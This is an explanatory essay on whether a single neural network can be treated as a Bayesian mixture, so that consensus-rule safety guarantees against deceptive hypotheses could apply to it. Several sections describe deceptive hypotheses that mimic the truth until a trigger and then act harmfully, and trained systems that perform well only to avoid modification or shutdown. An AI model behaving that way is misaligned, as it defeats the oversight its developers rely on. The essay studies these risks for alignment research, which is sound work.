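# Can a single trained neural network be treated as a mixture of hypotheses?

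## What do mixture guarantees need from a set of hypotheses?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. The result is a single function that takes an input and returns a prediction. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a list of hypotheses, which are rival explanations of the data. It assigns each hypothesis a probability, updates those probabilities as data arrive, and predicts by averaging over the list according to them. The list also lets us check whether two hypotheses that both fit the data so far disagree about the current case.

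Several proposals in AI safety have a learner act where its plausible explanations agree and ask a human where they differ. Some come with a mixture guarantee, which is a theorem that limits the harm a bad explanation can do, provided the true one has enough weight. But the most capable AI systems are neural networks, which have no list of explanations to check. Possible substitutes include the smaller networks left after switching off some units, separate circuits inside a network, the characters that a language model (a network trained to predict text) can simulate, and the spread of a model's answers to a repeated question. Whether any of these will work depends on what the theorems require.

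### Hypotheses, weights and mixtures

In this setting, a hypothesis is a rule that gives a prediction, usually as probabilities, for every possible input, including inputs that never appeared in training. For example, suppose a program learns to imitate a person who repeatedly chooses between two actions, a and b. One hypothesis is that the person chooses a with 90% probability in all circumstances. Another is that the person chooses a on weekdays and b at weekends.

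Before any data arrive, the learner gives every hypothesis a positive prior weight that expresses how plausible it is, with the weights summing to one. A common choice favours simplicity by writing each hypothesis as a computer program and halving its weight for every extra bit of length. Each time the person acts, the learner multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The results are the posterior weights, which express how plausible each hypothesis is after the data. A hypothesis that gave the action a low probability loses weight, and if it ruled the action out, its weight falls to zero.

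A mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of several hypotheses, with weights that sum to one. Suppose the following three hypotheses are left:

| | Posterior weight | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probability of a under the mixture is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.79. A learner that acts on the mixture will choose a about four times in five, and 0.79 alone does not show that a has a probability of only 0.1 under the third hypothesis.

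### Deceptive hypotheses

Averaging works well when mistakes do little harm, but less well when a single wrong action can do lasting damage and some hypothesis is wrong at exactly that point. A deceptive hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one until a chosen moment, then makes different ones. The input or circumstance in which this happens is its trigger.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raised this worry about trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Such a system might perform well during training to avoid being modified or shut down by its developers. It would then be likely to abandon the training objective as soon as it no longer needed to perform well on it. An explicit Bayesian learner faces the same problem, because some of its hypotheses may themselves describe agents with goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher,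 gave an extreme example in the comments on a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. One hypothesis might simulate an alien civilization whose members realize that they are in a simulation. They predict well so that the updating favours their hypothesis, and later turn on the learner's users.

Data cannot rule out such a hypothesis before its trigger occurs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why. For any hypothesis and any event that has never happened, a second program can copy the first until the event occurs and do something else afterwards. The two have made identical predictions so far, so every observation has multiplied their weights by the same factor, and the ratio between them is still the one set by the prior. If the copy is ten bits longer, it keeps about a thousandth of the original's weight until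 the event occurs. More training also does little to use up the possible triggers. The same paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that deceptive hypotheses would hold very little weight in a learner trained to imitate humans. One such hypothesis involves simulated beings who broadcast fake observations. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis would leave out the beings and draw the observations directly from the distribution the beings would use. They also note that a deceptive program must contain a part that imitates humans correctly. During training, the rest of the program only approves that part's output, which a constant function could do just as well. Paul Christiano,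 an alignment researcher, had objected to a similar argument in the 2021 discussion, pointing out that a subroutine is not always simpler than the program that contains it, since a short program can compute a longer one and then run it.

This dispute matters a good deal for the cost of a guarantee. The guarantee itself can be stated without settling it.

### The consensus rule

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human employee, in a world that never resets to undo its mistakes. Earlier theory on imitation had assumed repeated episodes, so a driving program that crashed would start again with a new car. At each step, the imitator either picks the action itself or queries the demonstrator, who then picks it.

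1. Compute the posterior weight of every hypothesis about the demonstrator. Only the steps at which the demonstrator acted count as data.
2. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and form a top set. A hypothesis belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α (alpha) is a number between zero and one that the designer chooses.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
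4. Add up these minimum probabilities. If the hypotheses disagree, the sum falls short of one, and the imitator queries with the probability left over.

The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and queries a human with the remaining probability. We can call this the consensus rule.

With α = 0.05, all three hypotheses in the table are in the top set. The threshold is highest for the third, at 0.05 × 1, and its weight of 0.1 is above that. The lowest probability for a is 0.1, from hypothesis 3, and the lowest for b is also 0.1, from hypothesis 1. These sum to 0.2, so the imitator queries with probability 0.8. With the same hypotheses and weights, the mixture assigns probability 0.79 to a.

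Querying also reduces the need for further queries if the demonstrator responds with a. The posterior weights become roughly 0.68, 0.30 and 0.01, hypothesis 3 drops out of the top set, and the query probability falls to 0.1 at the next choice of the same kind. If the demonstrator responds with b, hypothesis 3 leads with a weight of 0.43, the other two have 0.29 each, and the imitator keeps querying with probability 0.8.

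Now suppose hypothesis 3 is true, so the demonstrator would take a with probability 0.1. A learner that follows the mixture takes a with probability 0.79. Under the consensus rule, the imitator takes a itself with probability 0.1 and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.8, in which case the demonstrator takes a with probability 0.1. The total probability of a is therefore 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. This protection depends on α. At α = 0.2, hypothesis 3 is excluded from the top set, the query probability falls to 0.1, and the total probability of a rises to 0.81.

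### What the theorems establish

Suppose the true hypothesis, the one that matches the demonstrator exactly, has prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, it stays in the top set at every step. The proof uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. The expected value of this inverse never rises from one step to the next, and such a quantity has at most an α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α. In the three-hypothesis example, if the weights in the table are the prior and hypothesis 3 is true, then w = 0.1 and α = 0.05 guarantees only a 50% chance that hypothesis 3 always stays in the top set. Lowering α to 0.001 raises that to 99%.

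A learner could imitate perfectly by querying at every step, so the result would be worth little without a limit on queries. Write θ for the query probability at a given step. The expected sum of θ³ over the whole infinite run is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of available actions. Because the sum is finite, θ has to dwindle. The number of queries may still be infinite: if θ fell like one over the square root of the step number, the cubes would have a finite sum and the queries would not.

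An average over the top few hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, converges to the truth. Each of these hypotheses has at least a share α of the weight in such an average, so each must converge too, and they come to agree with one another. This bounds their squared disagreement on the data that the imitator sees. Because the imitator sees data only when it queries, the bound gains another factor of θ, which makes it cubic. With high probability, the imitator's own choices therefore come to match the demonstrator's while it asks for less and less help.

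The theorem most relevant to safety is about unlikely events. It shows that if a bad event is unlikely enough over a fixed number of steps when the demonstrator chooses every action, it is also unlikely when the imitator runs instead. In a single step, while the truth is in the top set, the imitator's probability for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's, because it is a minimum over a set that includes the demonstrator's. Queries add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. The total is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability, or 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 in the example above. It follows that the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Over many steps the factors multiply and the bound loosens, so that it shrinks only polylogarithmically (like a power of a logarithm) as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. The theorem also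 assumes a "fair" setting, in which the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

In a toy test of the algorithm, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each hypothesis sets the chance of a "yes" at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of the twelve combinations of client and feature, which gives about half a million hypotheses. A client quits when the recommendations so far are over a hundred times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, over 20 random seeds, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, and no client ever quit. Only three in eight steps required a recommendation, so there were about four queries for every hundred recommendation steps.

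That result is far better than the theorems guarantee. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although 32,768 cubed probabilities cannot sum to more than 32,768. The bound on unlikely events is just as loose. At these settings, it excludes nothing unless the demonstrator's own chance of the event is below about e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹. The theorems establish that queries dwindle and that rare events stay rare in the limit, but not how soon. The guarantee that the truth stays in the top set is much stronger, since here it fails with a probability of at most about five in a billion.

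### What the guarantee costs

The paper names two main weaknesses. The first is realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. The paper concedes that this will not hold in many real settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. It considers it plausible that a close enough approximation would do, but does not prove this. The second weakness is the choice of α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The designer does not know which hypothesis is true before learning, and the paper offers no general method for estimating w.

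The number of queries can also grow quickly as w shrinks. A mixture's total prediction error tends to grow with the logarithm of 1/w, but the consensus rule's bound on queries grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than w. A tighter proof might reduce some of this growth, but not all of it. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case with N equally plausible hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The learner can't tell when the hypothesis that disagrees is the true one, so it has to query about N times, which is 1/w.

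Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, accepted the scaling but found the case far-fetched. He argued that early observations would normally eliminate a large share of the false hypotheses at once, so the truth's weight would rise fast. Christiano replied that this phase ends once the surviving false hypotheses are all good at deception. After that, the number of queries depends on the ratio of their combined weight to the truth's weight. If the intended hypothesis takes a hundred more bits to specify than an effective deceptive one, that ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰, and no human could answer that many queries. The human's workload therefore depends on the disputed prior weight of deceptive hypotheses, which nobody in the exchange had a way to measure.

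Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if its mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty. The paper's positive results require the learner to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, which is similar to assuming that the set of hypotheses contains the truth.

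### Two related guarantees

Other mixture guarantees differ in their details but need much the same things. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous and the correct member is in the minority, the vote will be wrong. The safe choice is to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the method picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. For independent data drawn from a fixed source, the paper proves that, after enough observations, the probability of harm predicted by this cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability.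 This result again requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses no posterior weights. It takes k separate models and assumes that s of them are safe, without specifying which. In each round, its algorithm draws an output from a model picked at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all k. After R failed rounds it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s and R both set to one, the algorithm produces each output with the minimum probability that any model assigns to it, and abstains otherwise. On the three hypotheses in the table, it would abstain with probability 0.8, which is also the probability that the consensus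 rule queries.

The guarantee requires several safe models whose outputs overlap. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm mostly abstains.

### The four requirements

Four requirements follow from the way the consensus rule works, and the three-hypothesis example shows what goes wrong without each.

Mixture guarantees take a minimum over a set of hypotheses, so the hypotheses must be separable. This means we can pick out each one and run it as a complete rule, apart from the others. The mixture's output alone, 0.79, is not enough to find the minimum.

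Each hypothesis must also give a prediction on the input the learner is about to act on, and the learner must compare these predictions before acting. Comparing predictions on past inputs would not expose a deceptive hypothesis, because it agrees with the truth on all of them and differs only on the input that triggers the deception.

The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis having enough weight to be in the top set, because the rule does not protect against an error that every member of that set shares. If hypothesis 3 is true and its weight is 0.001 where α is 0.05, the imitator hardly ever queries and usually takes action a. If a learner has no explicit weights, whatever determines which hypotheses it considers should not leave out the true one.

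Finally, the learner must retain every hypothesis that the data have not refuted. The theorem requires only that the true hypothesis be retained, but the learner cannot yet tell which one that is. Bayesian updating retains them automatically, because hypotheses that have made the same predictions keep the same relative weight, although any whose weight is too small are left out of the top set. A learner that searches for one good fit discards the rest. If it kept only hypothesis 1, the minimum probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1, which sum to one, so it would never query. It would be just as confident if it had kept a deceptive hypothesis instead.

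A system that meets all four can measure hypothesis-level disagreement, which occurs when distinct hypotheses that all fit the training data make different predictions on the same input. In the 2021 discussion, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, said that retention is what makes the consensus rule attractive. The rule keeps many models and acts only when they agree, so it never acts when the true one disagrees. He saw no such assurance in training a single network. Using several networks does not automatically provide it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation of the rule an open question. They suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards one, but where catastrophe is possible they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers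 all the relevant modes of the posterior, meaning every distinct cluster of hypotheses that still has non-negligible weight.

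## Can a mixture be recovered from one model's predictions?

The consensus rule compares the predictions of separate hypotheses, but a trained network gives only one prediction for each input. That prediction might be an average over several hypotheses, like the 0.79 in the three-hypothesis example, but a single average does not contain enough information to recover its parts. Joint predictions about several outcomes can contain enough, but learning to make them requires data that most datasets lack.

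### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 50% can have two different causes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that they don't know which hypothesis is right, and more data, such as a dictionary entry, could reduce it. The coin toss has aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even when we know the right hypothesis, so nothing we could look up would settle how the coin will land.

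A learner that can ask for help should ask about the word but not the coin, and the consensus rule does this. If every leading hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5, the minimum probabilities for heads and tails sum to one, so the learner never asks for help with the coin.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of data points that overlap when we measure one feature but separate cleanly when we add a second. With only the first feature, the uncertainty looks irreducible, although measuring the second would remove it.

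### Entropy and its two parts

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us about the outcome. If outcome y has probability p(y), the entropy in bits is

H[p] = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

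D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y)).

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability we gave it. The KL divergence is the average extra surprise from predicting with q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If a coin always lands heads and we give heads a probability of 50%, the divergence is one bit.

With several hypotheses, we can split the total uncertainty about an outcome Y into two parts. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the standard formula for the epistemic part:

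I[Y; hypothesis] = H[average prediction] − average of H[each prediction],

where both averages use the hypotheses' weights. The first term on the right is the total uncertainty, and the second is the aleatoric part. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis, which is the amount by which learning the right hypothesis would reduce our uncertainty about the outcome, on average. It also equals the average KL divergence from each hypothesis's prediction to the mixture's, so it is zero when all the hypotheses agree. In the three-hypothesis example, the total is 0.74 bits, of which 0.54 are aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic.

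Mutual information is a weighted average, so it can be tiny when the consensus rule would certainly query. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.999 always predicts a, and another with weight 0.001 always predicts b. The mutual information is then only about 0.011 bits. But if α is 0.0005, both hypotheses are in the top set, each action has a minimum probability of zero across them, and the learner always queries. Low mutual information therefore does not rule out a plausible hypothesis that predicts something completely different.

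### One prediction, many mixtures

We have to know the hypotheses to calculate the mutual information. Suppose one learner knows that a coin is fair. Another knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and gives each possibility a weight of one half. Both predict heads with probability 0.5, so both have one bit of total uncertainty. The table adds a third learner, whose two hypotheses are less extreme.

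| Hypotheses (equal weights) | Probability of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Probability that two tosses match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads, always tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% heads, 40% heads | 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Fair coin only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the prediction of 0.5 cannot tell which row applies. The mean of 1 and 0 is 0.5, and so is the mean of 0.6 and 0.4, or of any two numbers equally far above and below 0.5. Unequal weights and more hypotheses give further possibilities. The epistemic part could be anything from zero to one bit.

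The same is true of complete rules. If a network's probabilities all lie strictly between zero and one, adding any small adjustment to them gives one hypothesis, subtracting it gives another, and the average of the two is the original network. Every such network is therefore a mixture in infinitely many ways, so calling it a mixture is uninformative unless something other than its predictions determines the components.

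The same predictions can be described with or without a deceptive hypothesis. Suppose a network gives a harmful action a probability of 1% on one input. We can describe the network as a mixture of two hypotheses that both match it on every other input. One has a weight of 99% and never takes the harmful action on that input. The other, which is deceptive, has a weight of 1% and always takes it. But we can also describe the network as a single hypothesis that takes the harmful action at random 1% of the time on that input.

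An explicit Bayesian learner does not have this problem, because its designer fixes the list of hypotheses before the learner receives any data. For a network, something else would have to fix the list, such as identifiable parts that each compute one of the hypotheses, or extra training data.

### Why ordinary labels are not enough

One idea is to train a network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each answer, while a second-order predictor outputs a distribution over such probabilities. For a coin, this would be a curve showing how plausible each chance of heads is. A narrow peak would mean low epistemic uncertainty, and a flat line would mean that every chance of heads is equally plausible.

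Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the observed outcome. Several methods score a second-order prediction by averaging an ordinary loss over the distribution it reports. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that this does not train a predictor to report its actual uncertainty. With the usual losses, committing to the average of several probabilities never scores worse than spreading the report over them, so the best score comes from a report with all its weight on a single value. After one toss that lands heads, the best-scoring report is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads. After seven heads in ten tosses, it is complete certainty that the chance of heads is exactly 0.7, and the reported confidence would be the same for any number of tosses.

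A common remedy is to add a penalty for reports that depart from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that if the penalty is too small, the predictor still reports complete certainty at every sample size, and if it is too large, the report never settles on the truth, even with unlimited data. The proofs don't rule out a range of penalties in between that avoids both problems. In simulations with a fair coin, they measured the entropy of the report on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution). With a penalty weight of 0.00001, the entropy was already 0 after ten tosses, while with a weight of 10 it was still 4.87 after 100,000. With a weight of 0.1, it fell more sensibly, from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. But at 10,000 tosses, the entropy was 3.4 with a weight of 0.1 and 6.5 with a weight of 10, so the designer's choice of penalty largely determined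 how uncertain the predictor appeared.

A different loss would not solve the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the negative result to any loss that compares a second-order report with a single observed outcome. In the coin example, a learner that believes in an even mixture of "always heads" and "always tails" gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and so does a learner that believes the coin is fair. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for both learners, and a report that is best for one is also best for the other. Since their honest reports differ, no loss of this kind can make each learner's honest report its only best one.

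These results leave open whether epistemic uncertainty can be measured by other means. Bengs and colleagues conclude that measuring it seems to require a prior, as in Bayesian learning, and that the prior will influence the measurement. A prior assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses, which a network lacks.

### Joint predictions

A joint prediction, which gives a probability to each combination of outcomes, can distinguish cases that look the same one toss at a time. As the last column of the table shows, two tosses of the same coin are certain to match under the mixture of "always heads" and "always tails", but have a 50% chance of matching if the coin is fair. The joint prediction also shows how the learner would update. After seeing one head, the learner with the mixture would predict another head with certainty, while the learner with the fair coin would stay at 50%.

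Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One learner treats coin tosses as independent, each with a one-third probability of tails. Another assigns a probability of one third to the coin always landing tails and two thirds to it always landing heads. Both give tails a probability of one third on the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

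The difference can affect decisions. In another of their examples, a system chooses two films to recommend to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Two of the available films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user. Two others each have a 50% chance, because each type loves a different one and dislikes the other. A system that scores each film separately picks the two 62% films, leaving a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither. A system with accurate joint predictions picks the other pair, and the user is almost certain to like one of them.

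Wen and colleagues also show that joint predictions can in principle recover the whole mixture. Under certain technical conditions, as the number of outcomes predicted together grows, the error in the joint prediction approaches the error in the learner's posterior over hypotheses, which they call "environments". A learner whose joint predictions were right for every number of inputs would therefore have the right weights on the right hypotheses.

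Many learners update their parameters after each observation and do not go back over old data. Wen and colleagues also prove that for such a learner to keep making accurate predictions, even just one outcome at a time, its parameters must retain almost all the information that the data hold about future outcomes jointly.

*The Neural Testbed*, a benchmark for joint predictions, found that some popular Bayesian deep learning methods do poorly on them even when they predict single outcomes accurately. Joint predictions are also hard to test. According to *Evaluating high-order predictive distributions in deep learning* (2022), the number of outcomes a test must consider together to tell good methods from bad ones increases greatly with the dimension of the inputs. An ordinary classifier doesn't make joint predictions. It gives one distribution per input, and multiplying these together treats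 every outcome as independent, which is right for flips of a coin known to be fair but wrong for flips of a coin whose bias is uncertain.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to make joint predictions directly. Each training input comes with two independent answers, such as two people's labels for the same image. The network predicts the first answer, then predicts the second given the first. The paper compares this to a student peeking at someone else's work. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking. Likewise, seeing one toss of a coin known to be fair does not help predict the next.

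The amount of improvement gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y, and p(y|y) for its probability after the network has seen y as the other answer. The variance of the true probability around the network's prediction is then

p(y) × (p(y|y) − p(y)).

For heads on a fair coin this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For a coin with either two heads or two tails, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is correct because the true probability is either 0 or 1 and the prediction is 0.5.

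The formula requires the network's predictions about pairs to be calibrated, meaning that pairs given a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when it gives the correct average of the true probabilities, and the correct amount of variation in them, among inputs it does not distinguish. For yes-or-no answers, they also show how to use a separate set of paired answers to get valid error bounds from a network that is not well calibrated. With only one answer per input, such bounds are impossible in general without assumptions about how the answers are generated.

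One test of the method used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label, along with the squared error of that prediction. An ensemble of eight separately trained networks predicted an error of 0.014 from the disagreement among its members, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the actual error rose to 0.148, while the ensemble still predicted 0.014. Its members largely made the same mistakes, so their disagreement did not rise with the error. The best network trained on pairs predicted 0.054 on the original task and 0.153 on the harder one, against actual errors of 0.052 and 0.150.

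In a second test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, in varied wording, but had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave the statement "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 3.2% after it was shown the same statement as another answer. The ratio is about 0.25, so under the theory the chance that the statement is false is at most 75%. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually at or below this kind of bound. The ratio filtered out false statements as well as or better than other methods, including grouping sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. But it sometimes exceeded one, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases reached about 10,000. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating predictions over all possible pairs of sentences.

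The third test is the closest to a safety problem. Experts cross a grid with a frozen lake, part of which is unsafe. They always know where the unsafe patch is, but the network that imitates them is given its location only half the time. Plain imitation would sometimes lead the network across the patch. When the patch was hidden, the network trained on pairs rejected every route across the lake and went around. It learned to do this without examples of expert mistakes, because the training pairs showed two experts in the same episode avoiding the same patch, which meant that their choice of route depended on something the network could not observe.

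### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this to any number of answers per input. Its example is a model that predicts whether an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. A prediction of 50% might mean that the scans are all ambiguous, or that half clearly need a cast, half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which is which. The data look the same in both cases if each scan has one label. A second doctor's opinion on each scan distinguishes them, because two doctors disagree about half the ambiguous scans but none of the clear ones.

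A predictor is higher-order calibrated if the mixture it reports matches the real mixture of answer distributions among all the inputs that receive the same report. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that such a predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over those inputs, whatever process generated the data. With k labels per input, a predictor can achieve an approximate version that determines the first k moments of the mixture, which are the averages of p, p², …, pᵏ, where p is the probability of an answer.

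Two labels are enough to determine a mixture's mean and variance, but very different mixtures can share both. For example, one mixture gives equal weight to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Another gives a weight of 0.96 to a fair coin and 0.02 each to "always heads" and "always tails". Two tosses match with a probability of 0.52 under both mixtures, and three tosses do not distinguish them either. The probabilities first differ at four tosses, but only slightly, with four heads having a probability of 7.8% under the first mixture and 8.0% under the second. The difference is clear at ten tosses, where ten heads have a probability of 0.3% under the first and 2.1% under the second. Finding a rare but extreme component therefore takes many answers to the same question.

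In experiments on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues also found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per image, with a significant gain from using more than two. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or closely cropped, which people could still identify easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that labellers disagreed on. However, the number of labelled inputs the method needs can grow like the number of possible answers raised to the power k.

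Even a perfect result would not give the consensus rule all it requires, because the components are distributions of answers on inputs that the model treats alike, not complete rules. Suppose a factory makes coins in sets of two, and every coin has either two heads or two tails. Tossing one coin from each set twice would show that each tossed coin always lands the same way, but not whether its partner matches it. The hypotheses about a set might be "both heads" and "both tails", or they might be "heads then tails" and "tails then heads". To distinguish these cases, we would have to toss both coins from the same set, which corresponds to collecting joint data across different inputs, as Wen and colleagues did.

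### Do such data exist for safety questions?

For some questions, several people can judge whether the same answer from a language model is acceptable. Their labels would help to separate requests on which people disagree from those the model has not learned to handle. But if a false but persuasive answer fools nearly everyone, the labels will agree and be wrong.

Paired demonstrations are harder to get. The frozen lake test needed two experts to face the same hidden danger, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. The consensus rule assumes a world that never resets, so nobody can return to a situation to demonstrate it again. Real outcomes have the same problem, since a health outcome, as Ahdritz and colleagues note, occurs only once per patient. The consequences of deploying a particular AI system at a particular time also occur only once.

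Ahdritz and colleagues mention training a small network to copy a large one, where we can sample the large network's answer to the same question as often as we like. The small network can then learn how uncertain to be about the large network's answers. But those answers would still not show whether the large network is right, or whether some deceptive hypothesis would have produced the same ones.

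Collecting more labels per input does not help against a deceptive hypothesis whose trigger has never occurred. If the deceptive hypothesis agrees with the true one about single answers on every earlier input, it also agrees about any number of independent answers, so the extra labels cannot shift weight between them.

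## Does training produce one hypothesis or an average over many?

When a deceptive hypothesis and the true one have made the same predictions so far, an explicit Bayesian learner keeps both. What a neural network keeps depends on how training chooses among the functions that fit the data equally well. In Bayesian terms, a trained network might be the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, or a function that outputs the posterior average. In the three-hypothesis example, the readings lead to different predictions:

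| Reading of the network | Probability it gives to a | After retraining from a new random start |
|---|---|---|
| Single best hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.9 again |
| Random draw | 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1 (with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%) | A fresh draw |
| Posterior average | 0.79 | 0.79 again |

### The single best hypothesis

A hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave the data. The hypothesis with the highest posterior weight is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Finding it is equivalent to minimizing a loss that penalizes hypotheses for giving the data low probability and for having low prior weight. Neural network training also minimizes a loss, and in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano said that searching for a network seemed analogous to searching for a MAP estimate.

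A MAP estimate gives a prediction on every input, but it fails the retention requirement because it keeps no other hypotheses to compare with. If a deceptive hypothesis has even slightly more posterior weight than the true one, the MAP estimate is the deceptive hypothesis alone, and the true one has no effect on predictions. Training again selects the same hypothesis.

Christiano expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses for a consensus could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by the ratio of deceptive weight to true weight. He expected the same ratio to increase the number of queries.

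In a related exchange that year, Cohen argued that the consensus rule need not be slower than an idealized MAP search. Such a search already evaluates many hypotheses to find the best one, so the consensus rule only has to keep the runners-up. His critic replied that deep learning saves computation by skipping this comparison. Training keeps one set of parameters at a time and adjusts it step by step to reduce the loss. The intermediate networks are poor runners-up because they resemble the final network and are mostly worse. Getting N hypotheses would take N training runs, and each prediction would take N times as much computation.

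Cohen's point holds for a search that ranks hypotheses, but ordinary training does not rank them. He acknowledged that adapting the rule to neural networks might be hard, and described the remaining problem as extracting diverse models from a network.

Hubinger first objected that the proposal assumed a perfectly Bayesian network, but withdrew the objection when Shah pointed out that the Bayesian part was the training process. He still thought that most of the danger lay in how gradient descent, the standard training method, departs from Bayesian inference. If gradient descent reaches a deceptive hypothesis more easily than its posterior weight implies, a theorem about posterior weights gives little protection.

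### A random draw from the posterior

If training draws from the posterior, one network still contains only one hypothesis, but we could collect others by retraining from new random starting points. We could then estimate each hypothesis's weight from how often it turned up. This could satisfy all four requirements, but it would mean training many networks. To have a 95% chance of including hypothesis 3, which has a weight of 0.1, we would need 29 networks. For a hypothesis with a small weight w, we would need about 3/w.

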